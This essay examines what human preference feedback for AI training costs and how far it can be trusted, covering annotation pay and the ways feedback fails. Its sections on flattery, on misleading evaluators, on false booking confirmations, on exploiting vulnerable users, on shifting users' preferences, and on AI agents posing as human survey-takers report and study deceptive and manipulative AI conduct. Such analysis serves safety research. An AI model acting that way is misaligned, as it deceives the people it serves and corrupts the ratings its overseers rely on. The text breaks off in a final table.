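Developers nevertheless spend far more on people than they did a year ago. Mercor, a company founded in 2023, supplies AI developers with contractors who write training material and grade AI answers. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (The Information, July 2026) put the company's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same documents, adds that about two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors.

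Mercor has other large competitors, and some of its customers are outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That figure is less reliable than Mercor's accounts because it came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

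The best-known wages come from job adverts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170, and software engineers up to $120. The $400 offer is unusually high even for lawyers, whose typical range in Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* is $55 to $150 or more. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) puts the average across Mercor at $110, and cautions that adverts don't show how common specialist work is or how regularly contractors get paid hours.

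Pay also depends heavily on the supplier. In early December, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared adverts open to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance, and found a median rate of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another. Across all fields and countries, the same site's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) found a median of $50 an hour. That median counts every advert equally, however many hours of work it offers, so it may be well above what a typical annotator earns. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* estimated average American pay at $31 an hour in early 2026.

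Most of this money pays for skill. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that the contractors who grade AI answers for companies like Mercor include lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs. If anybody's opinion costs $12 an hour and a Mercor contractor's costs $110, nearly nine tenths of the contractor's pay is for something other than an opinion. Some of that premium presumably pays for fluent writing or reliability, but most of it must be for expertise. The same premium exists within one platform, since Prolific advertises up to $150 an hour for lawyers who train and evaluate AI models.

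*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) gives an example of the skilled work involved. Katya lost her work in content marketing to AI, then joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. One task took hours. Developers pay for such lists because no objective test can show whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good.

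But a copywriter's list of criteria is largely a prediction of what readers will like. If an AI system predicted readers' reactions better than Katya does, it could replace her list. Its predictions would still have to be checked against the reactions of actual readers, who need no expertise and would probably be paid at the survey rate.

Nobody publishes how much of the industry's spending goes to preference reports rather than to expert judgments of correctness. The two are hard to separate when a lawyer picks the better of two contracts partly because it is sound and partly because it reads well. Mercor's growth is good evidence that developers need human experts in 2026, but it only weakly supports the idea that preference reports will be the last thing they need from people.

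### Ten thousand comparisons

Experts cost much more than other people for the same job. Ten thousand comparisons at three minutes each take 500 hours. At $12 an hour, the pay is $6,000, and Prolific's fee for companies brings the total to about $8,600. At $110 an hour, Mercor's average, the pay is $55,000, and a supplier that passes two thirds of its revenue on to the experts would charge the customer $82,500.

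Now suppose the developer asks each person every question three times, on different days, to find their usual answer. That takes 1,500 usable hours. Some people will quit or fail the checks, and if a quarter of the paid hours come from them, the developer has to pay for 2,000 hours.

| Who answers | Hourly pay | Asked once | Cost per question | Asked three times, with a quarter of the work discarded | Cost per question |
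|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | $12 | $8,600 | $0.86 | $34,300 | $3.43 |
| Average Mercor contractors | $110 | $82,500 | $8.25 | $330,000 | $33 |
| Lawyers at the highest advertised rate | $400 | $300,000 | $30 | $1,200,000 | $120 |

A quarter may be optimistic for a study that lasts several days. In the kidney experiment, only 404 of 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions. If those 404 had each done three paid sessions and the others had each done one, 45% of the paid sessions would have been wasted. At that rate, the survey participants' answers would cost about $47,000.

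Asking three times quadruples the price in the table, which may be worth paying when the developer needs to know what one person wants. A developer who wants to know what a group prefers would do better to spend the money on new people, with a small share of repeats to measure consistency. Repeating one question in twenty would add only about 5% to the cost.

Even the careful version is cheap by the industry's standards. At $3.43 per question, Mercor's revenue for half a year would pay for about 179 million questions, each asked three times. For short comparisons that anyone can make, cost is unlikely to be the reason good reports are scarce.

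### Prices after AI passes the experts

The $400 rate has to compete with what a lawyer can earn from clients. Once AI systems judge legal arguments better than lawyers do, a developer has no reason to pay lawyers for that judgement, and their other work may pay less too. The job in the example would then cost $8,600 instead of $82,500, because the developer would want only what any user of the system could supply.

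Foody (2026) expects the opposite, arguing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He is Mercor's chief executive and was announcing a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion, so he has an obvious interest in this being true. His claim also draws on three years in which experts could still correct the models, and it may not hold once they can't. But he usefully distinguishes the skill of doing a task from knowing how a particular company does it, with its own policies and standards of quality. How a company does a task is partly a matter of preference. A firm that wants its letters to sound cautious isn't right or wrong about that, and an AI system that writes better letters would still have to find out what the firm wants.

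Mercor's plans suggest it doesn't expect to depend on its current business. 茄子 reports that the company forecasts less than a third of its revenue will come from AI model makers by 2030, and that it has bought a startup that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Some researchers think such simulations could replace part of the human feedback. Mercor also expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors are still its main cost, less than half of what customers spend would reach the people giving the answers.

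The survey rate could rise or fall. It is the minimum that Prolific recommends as fair pay, but the platform allows as little as £6 or $8 an hour. If AI made most people richer, they would probably want more than $12 to spend an hour comparing chatbots. If it pushed wages down, many would accept less. The cost of checking is more likely to rise, because AI agents can now take paid surveys.

The length of the work being compared affects the cost more than any of the factors above. Comparing research papers or whole programs might take an hour instead of three minutes, which would raise the price of a comparison at the survey rate from 86 cents to about $17. That is twice what a short comparison by the average Mercor contractor costs now.

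### Ratings from users

A company with a popular product can get short reports almost for free. *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023) points out that companies like Google and Meta have so many users that they don't need to pay people to label preferences. But the paper aimed to train for business value as well as better text, and what is good for business can differ from what users would say they want.

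The simplest user rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike paid annotators, users rate answers to questions they really asked, so they know whether the answer helped. But a thumb rating covers only one reply, and the Bradley-Terry model needs a choice between two, so some chatbots occasionally show two replies and ask which is better.

Developers also can't easily tell why a user left no rating. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are pleased and half are disappointed, and that 5% of the pleased users click thumbs-up while 2% of the disappointed ones click thumbs-down. About 71% of the ratings will be positive, however many people use the chatbot. A paid annotator has to answer every question, so the developer at least knows who was asked.

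In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The update included several other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

On public comparison sites, the best known of which is Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models, votes for one, and then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty from deciding the vote, unless the style reveals the model. But the visitors are volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots, and most of them probably don't check the facts in a reply before voting. Long, heavily formatted replies won so often that Chatbot Arena began adjusting its rankings for style.

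With either source, the developer rarely knows how long the person thought, can't easily ask them the same question again a week later, and often knows nothing about them, so the reports are usually less useful for checking other sources. Users' ratings are probably most useful for spotting where a product is failing. The developer can then pay a smaller number of people to look carefully at those failures.

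### Limits that money doesn't easily lift

Fewer people now agree to answer surveys. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone polls was 36% in 1997 and 6% in 2018. Official surveys have higher response rates, but these have fallen too. The rate for the monthly survey behind the US unemployment figure fell from about 90% in 2013 to below 70% by 2025. In Britain, the equivalent survey got answers from about 17% of its sample in 2023, and the statistics office suspended some of its figures.

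A survey can be accurate despite a low response rate. When Pew examined its own polls in 2012, at a response rate of 9%, they matched large government surveys on many questions. But they were badly wrong on volunteering, which 55% of Pew's respondents said they had done in the past year, compared with 27% in a government survey. Evidently, people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys. A developer asking how patient or obliging a chatbot should be might well get a sample with too many volunteers in it.

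Paid platforms avoid refusals by recruiting people who have already signed up, but this only hides the problem. Nobody can calculate what share of the public would have joined, so the developer has no response rate that could reveal it.

Higher pay attracts more people, but it can't make one person concentrate for longer. 科技迷M reports that Katya, a contractor whose client had cancelled her first project, accepted another on a Sunday evening. She rated chatbot conversations on tone and other criteria until she had to sleep, because she was afraid that this work would disappear too. A contractor in that position has a strong reason to work while exhausted, and higher pay per task would strengthen it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unpaid training and waiting for work among the conditions of American data workers.

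Shorter sessions with more people would help, but would require more recruiting and qualifying tests. They don't help when an assistant has to suit one particular user, who would need five hours to make a hundred three-minute comparisons.

Small groups are expensive to find. A random sample of 10,000 people will include about 50 from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, which is enough to estimate what share of the group prefers something to within about 14 percentage points. Getting that down to 5 points takes about 400 members of the group, and a developer would have to screen about 80,000 people to find them. At the survey rate, a one-minute screening question would cost roughly $23,000 with fees, not including the cost of collecting comparisons.

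A large AI company can afford that, but it can only screen people who are available. People without an internet connection won't appear on an online platform, and people who distrust AI companies may refuse at any price. Others, such as young children and people with advanced dementia, can't give the kind of report that developers collect, even though AI systems may be used to look after them.

Reports about lasting effects also take time, and hiring more people doesn't shorten the wait. Ten thousand people can make 500 hours' worth of comparisons in an afternoon, but a developer who wants to know how people feel after a year of talking to an AI companion has to wait a year. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

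## How an AI system can change the reports it is trained on

Training rewards an AI system for good ratings, however it gets them. Even when every report comes from a person, the system that person is judging can distort the report, just as fatigue, unreliable memories and badly worded questions do.

Suppose Ines asks a chatbot for help after a quarrel with her brother. It could earn a good rating by giving her useful advice. It could also flatter her by saying she was right all along, or deceive her by saying it had sent her apology when the email had bounced. Or it could keep her company every evening until she cares less about her brother and more about the chatbot. That would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the AI system they are judging. If the chatbot had flattered or deceived Ines, she might change her rating once she knew more, but after a preference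 shift she could know everything and still be sincerely satisfied.

The chatbot doesn't have to intend any of this, because training makes highly rated replies more common whatever the reason for the ratings.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

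A 2025 preprint of the same study reports that the models sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. People post on that forum to ask strangers to judge them, so the replies may be blunter than most human advice.

In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Some talked to a flattering version and others to a less approving one. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the model's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were keener to use it again.

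Some of the difference may have arisen because the less approving version made people more self-critical. But a developer who trained on those quality ratings would still get the version that left people less inclined to apologise.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and had been trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's other changes included fresher data and a different use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have encouraged flattery. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

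Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process and decided to trust the users. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

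The user trial was unlikely to catch the model's flattery, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new training signal. If people favour flattery in ratings used to train a model, they will probably favour it in ratings used to test one. The expert testers instead checked whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the individual changes, so the episode is evidence that ratings can favour flattery, but weaker evidence of how strongly they do.

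### Ratings of risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used AI to judge whether each conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

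Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users sent personal messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

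Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may genuinely want to hand over some decisions, so the high ratings don't prove that users were mistaken. The researchers mostly measured the risk of harm, because they usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation. But if the person who wrote "it wasn't me" had already clicked thumbs-up, the developer would have had a positive rating for a reply the person later regretted.

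### Faults that people can't see

An approval rating can also be wrong because the rater missed a mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training hardly changed the share of answers and programs that were correct, but evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs and, depending on the reward model, 6.0 or 9.4 points more of the answers.

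People also got worse at spotting mistakes. On problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer more often after training, by 18.3 percentage points for programs and up to 24.1 for stories. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote code that was harder to read.

This result became well known, but the story experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have determined the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, training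 raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading effect disappeared.

They didn't rerun the human evaluations or the programming experiment, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. In the programming experiment, the software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give the reward model the information it needs. The results may be more relevant to work that is too long or difficult for anyone to check properly.

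Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a trip. The booking system failed, but the users couldn't see this, and they tended to give bad ratings when a model admitted the failure. The models learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

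The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained became more likely to talk users out of booking. That behavior is harder to detect, because a remark about bad weather in New York could be sincere advice.

### When only a few people reward the behaviour

Williams and colleagues also found that a model can learn a harmful behaviour even when very few people reward it. In simulated therapy conversations, 2% of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

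Suppose 98 of 100 users reward only sound advice and the other two reward only encouragement. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets 98 good ratings, while one that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets 100. A developer who looks only at ratings will judge the second chatbot to be better.

Tests that average over many users can easily miss this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding standard safety data to the training improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

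Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable users' traits into their descriptions. Real people give less obvious clues, although the effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce this behaviour, but they don't show how often it happens in products.

### Scoring a system by preferences it helped to form

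Even if a developer removed every flattering reply and hidden fault, they would still have to decide which of a person's preferences to use when those preferences change. Standard training assumes a fixed reward function, R(s, a), for action a in situation s. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses R(s, a; θ), where θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same conversation can have several scores, depending on which θ the developer uses.

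Ines's chatbot could follow either of two policies, or ways of choosing what to say. Under policy A, the chatbot encourages her to spend her evenings with friends and family. This policy scores 0.7 out of 1 by her initial preferences and doesn't change them. Under policy B, the chatbot keeps her talking to it. This policy scores 0.4 by her initial preferences, because she would rather see other people. But after a few months of policy B, she prefers the chatbot's company, and by her new preferences the policy scores 0.9.

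| Preferences used for scoring | θ in the formula | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | θ at the start | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| Those she ends with | θ at the end | 0.7 | 0.9 | B |
| Those she would have after careful, well-informed reflection | an idealised θ | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on what she would conclude |

A system trained to maximise approval after the interaction will choose policy B, although Ines would have rejected it at the start. She reports honestly throughout, but her score for policy B would have been 0.4 before she used it and is 0.9 afterwards.

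Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles scoring by final preferences, the ones a person ends up with, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. Reading two short replies about a landlord probably won't change what an annotator wants, but a year of nightly conversation could change a user a good deal.

Scoring by first preferences removes the direct reward for making people easier to please, but it can also keep them from outgrowing those preferences. The numbers for policy B would also fit a man who finds opera dull until an AI system has played him enough of it. Most people would approve of that change, but a system scored by his first preferences would never cause it. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that people can reach opposite verdicts on the same mathematics when the story changes.

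Acting on someone's first preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system scored by his first preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Idealised preferences would avoid both problems if anyone knew what they were. Let p be the probability that Ines would endorse her new preferences after careful reflection, and suppose that policy A would score 0.2 by those preferences. The expected scores are then:

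Policy A: 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.7 − 0.5p

Policy B: 0.4 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p = 0.4 + 0.5p

Policy B is better if p is above 0.3, assuming that a point by Ines's old preferences is worth the same as a point by her new ones. The developer also has to estimate p. The obvious way is to ask Ines, but her answer may depend on whether she has already been using policy B.

Recommendation systems often score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, as measured by clicks. If one evening of policy B were enough to change Ines's preferences, it would score 0.4 that evening and 0.9 every evening after. By the third evening its total would be 2.2, compared with 2.1 for policy A. A developer could remove this incentive to change her preferences by training the system to maximize its score over only the next evening or two. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon creates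 other problems. For example, a system needs a longer horizon to learn to avoid clickbait, which attracts attention at first but loses trust later.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that a system should act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If doing nothing scores 0.5 by both of Ines's sets of preferences, the chatbot can't follow either policy, because policy B scores lower than that by her old preferences and policy A scores lower by her new ones. They compared eight rules for choosing among preferences and found that each either risked influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be practical.

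### Evidence that conversations change people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models trying to persuade them. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

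This is strong evidence that a conversation can change the opinions a person reports, and that a developer can train a model to be more persuasive. But the researchers had told the models to persuade people, whereas a model trained on ratings would have to learn that changing people's minds earns better ratings. Opinions on a policy may also be easier to change than preferences about how to spend an evening.

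In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts, people who talked to the flattering version of the model were less willing to make amends and gave it better ratings, even though nobody had told the model to change what people wanted. The researchers measured willingness and ratings right after one conversation, so the change may not have lasted. Much less evidence exists about months of use, when a preference shift would matter most.

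### Two responses from 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. They regard some influence as natural and unavoidable, and criticise Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule because following it would so often mean doing nothing. They would let a system try to improve a person's wellbeing only if it doesn't set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, lead them somewhere they would later regret, change their preferences too far or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

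The limit on regret has the same weakness as scoring by final preferences. Kanwal and Tran define regret by the preferences a person has at the end, and by then Ines is happy with policy B. The limit on how much preferences may change would probably stop policy B, but it could also stop the man from learning to like opera.

Kanwal and Tran propose measuring changes in preferences against a baseline that suits the situation. A teaching system, for example, could be compared with a human tutor, who is also supposed to change what students care about. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the baseline and how much change to allow, and Kanwal and Tran leave both choices open. They also accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences come from something like addiction.

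*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) focuses on the people who give the ratings. Someone supervising an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of steps. They get tired, lose practice doing the work themselves, and start approving plans because they read smoothly. If the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which further weaken supervisors' judgement by making them even less likely to look closely.

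Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and have evidence for parts of it. Studies have found that people who rely on AI can lose skills and miss errors, and that experienced programmers sometimes assume an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. Neither finding shows that training on such people's approval makes the problem worse over time.

If Ines gets used to asking the chatbot what she should want, the preference reports used to train it will increasingly reflect its own suggestions. This would be harder to guard against than an error of skill, such as a supervisor failing to notice that an agent has deleted a file. Software could catch that error, but it can't look up what Ines would have wanted without the chatbot's suggestions.

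### What might protect the reports

A developer could wait before asking for a rating. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Waiting helps when the user later discovers the problem. Ines will probably find out that her brother never got the apology, and may realise that flattering advice has prolonged the quarrel. But a delay makes a preference shift harder to detect, because it gives policy B more time to change the user's preferences.

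People who regret using a system may also have left before the developer surveys them. If 30 users in 100 regret using it, and 20% of them answer a later survey compared with 60% of the others, only 6 of the 48 respondents will report regret. The developer will measure a regret rate of 12.5% instead of 30%.

Another defence is to use raters who have never interacted with the system. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 804 people read about an invented conflict and an AI model's response to it. They also rated flattering responses about 9% higher, although the researchers had asked them to judge parts of the situation from the user's point of view.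 Predicted ratings from a panel of such raters would show the same preference for flattery.

Outside raters are most useful for judging whether a reply was honest or harmful. They can't report what Ines wants, and policy B has changed her own report of it.

Developers can also check ratings against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. For example, they can check an airline's records to see whether a booking exists. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether supervisors notice them, and comparing the agent's summary with a log of what it did. To test for flattery, a developer could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side and see whether it tells both people they were right. These checks work well for faults that somebody has thought to look for, but blocking one bad behaviour can lead a model to learn a subtler one,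 as happened in the booking experiment.

A developer can detect preference shifts by randomly giving some users policy A, some policy B and some no chatbot, and later asking them all what they want. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar study from before the 2018 US election, in which researchers got randomly chosen people to deactivate their Facebook accounts. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. A trial like this could show that policy B had changed people like Ines, but not whether the change was good for them.

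Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see an AI system's suggestion. A developer could extend this to preferences by asking Ines, before she first uses the chatbot, which changes in herself she would welcome. The chatbot can't have influenced that report, but she would be guessing about a life she hasn't tried, and the developer can't collect the report again once she has used the chatbot for months.

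## Reports that are faked or strategically misstated

A developer could shield annotators from all influence and still collect bad reports. Some annotators let an AI model answer for them, and others may misstate their preferences to push a shared system toward what they actually want.

### How AI answers get into human data

The simplest way for annotators to fake an explanation of why one reply is better is to paste both replies into a chatbot and submit whatever it writes. According to Futurism, a spokeswoman for Mercor said that some of its contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs. Other annotators write their own answers and use AI only to tidy them, and the developer usually can't tell these answers from copied ones. In the most extreme case, the annotator just collects the payment for a task that an AI agent opened in a browser and completed in full.

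*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire completed by 155 people. Of the 100 researchers among them who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in the summer of 2025. Based on admissions of AI use and signs such as large amounts of pasted text, they suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific had used AI, compared with 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

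Suspected AI users were also more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. A chatbot may have chosen those answers, or the participants may have clicked at random. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed an easy reading question, compared with 91% of the others, yet every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Some people therefore probably used AI for the written answers and rushed through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

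### Agents that take the whole survey

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can pass for people by comparing 3,242 Americans with nine agent set-ups, each of which took the same survey 40 times. The survey asked for words that people associate with AI, some ratings, and a short written explanation. Three set-ups used free software and models that ran on the researchers' own computer, two combined free software with a commercial model, and four were commercial products.

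Each of the nine agent set-ups failed at least one of the survey's bot checks, but no single check reliably caught them all. Free and commercial agents tended to fail different checks. Free-text answers separated agents from people best, because the content of every set-up's writing was far from the human average. Response times and ratings were much closer to the human average.

The free set-ups cost only electricity to run, and the most expensive commercial agent cost $1.81 per survey. Human participants earned £0.75, or about $1, so eight of the nine set-ups cost less to run than the survey paid. These figures leave out the computer and the effort of getting accounts.

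Free text doesn't help much with the most common kind of preference report, a click on one of two replies. Rilla and colleagues also compared averages, so their results don't establish how often a developer could correctly identify one person's text. Agents have probably improved since the tests in early 2026, when some of the models were already old.

Commercial agents don't always try to pass for people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity 90 times each to complete a version of their drone survey. Google's agent refused every time. Anthropic's completed 35 surveys but refused all 30 that asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's completed seven of the 30 it was given with that request, and each time chose the option saying it couldn't promise to avoid AI. Across all versions, the agents declared AI involvement in 61 of the 63 surveys they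 completed. They completed fewer surveys when they were asked to avoid detection.

Whether an AI agent admits to using AI depends partly on the user's instructions. When Rilla and colleagues instructed their agents to claim to be human, Perplexity's admitted using AI in only about 8% of runs. A company can train its own product to refuse such instructions, but it can't control a free model running on somebody else's computer.

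### The dispute over how common this is

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) reported building an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. He also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

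His agent could also guess what researchers hoped to find. It correctly identified the purpose of an experiment on support for military strikes in 85% to 96% of trials, depending on the version. An agent working as an annotator might guess which reply the developer hopes will win.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a well-run platform without arousing suspicion, and that Westwood didn't test whether an AI could keep an account this way. They also complain that he withheld his code. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply. One coauthor of the reply works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

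The best evidence that AI agents are still rare on most online survey platforms comes from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), for which Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the flagged answers looked like the work of older, cruder bots. Differences between the platforms' human respondents affected data quality several times more than agents did.

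Prolific built the detector and paid for the study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that in a trial the detector correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, and Westwood points out that outsiders can't test the detector. Checking the quality of answers wouldn't catch an agent that the detector missed, because the chatbots that Gordon's team ran for comparison beat people on nearly every measure of quality.

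In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI agents, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If every agent fails and people online fail as often as people in person, about 4% of participants on the platform with the lowest failure rate were agents. The true figure could be lower, since people at home may be more careless and so fail more often.

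Such tests can also flag more humans than agents when agents are rare. If 10 of 1,000 participants are agents, a test that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2.4% of the humans will flag about 24 humans.

Agents were probably rare on the better platforms in early 2026, but that may not last. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't be confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. Skilled annotation also pays much better than a short survey, so people have more reason to automate it.

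### What a small share of fake answers does

Fake answers bias an average by their share of all answers multiplied by the gap between the average fake answer and the average real one. If 10% of answers are synthetic and their average differs from the human average by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the overall average moves by 2 points. For 1,000 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the sampling error is 25/√1000, or about 0.8 points, so the bias is about two and a half times the error that the developer would normally report.

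| Share of fake answers | Bias, if they differ by 20 points | Number of answers at which sampling error equals the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 15,625 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 977 |
| 10% | 2 | 156 |
| 40% | 8 | 10 |

If 1% of answers are fake, a developer with 500 answers can mostly ignore them, but with 100,000 answers the same share of fakes would matter more than the sampling error.

The 20-point difference is an assumption. If a chatbot's answers are close to the human average, they will hardly move it, but the data may understate how much people disagree. In the drone survey, suspected AI answers were more alike than human ones.

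Training can magnify this bias, as it can the bias of exhausted raters. Suppose people are evenly split between two replies, and 10% of the recorded choices come from an AI model that always picks the longer one. The longer reply then gets 55% of the recorded choices, and with the same penalty as in the earlier example, a fully trained chatbot would in theory write it 88% of the time.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

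A real person can also give a false report on purpose. Suppose Owen, Rosa and Hana share an assistant at work, and each tells the developer how blunt it should be, from 0 to 100. Owen wants 20, Rosa wants 40 and Hana wants 60, and each is less happy the further the setting is from their own choice. If the developer uses the average, Hana can get closer to 60 by asking for 100. The others can then respond:

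| What happens | Owen's report | Rosa's report | Hana's report | Average |
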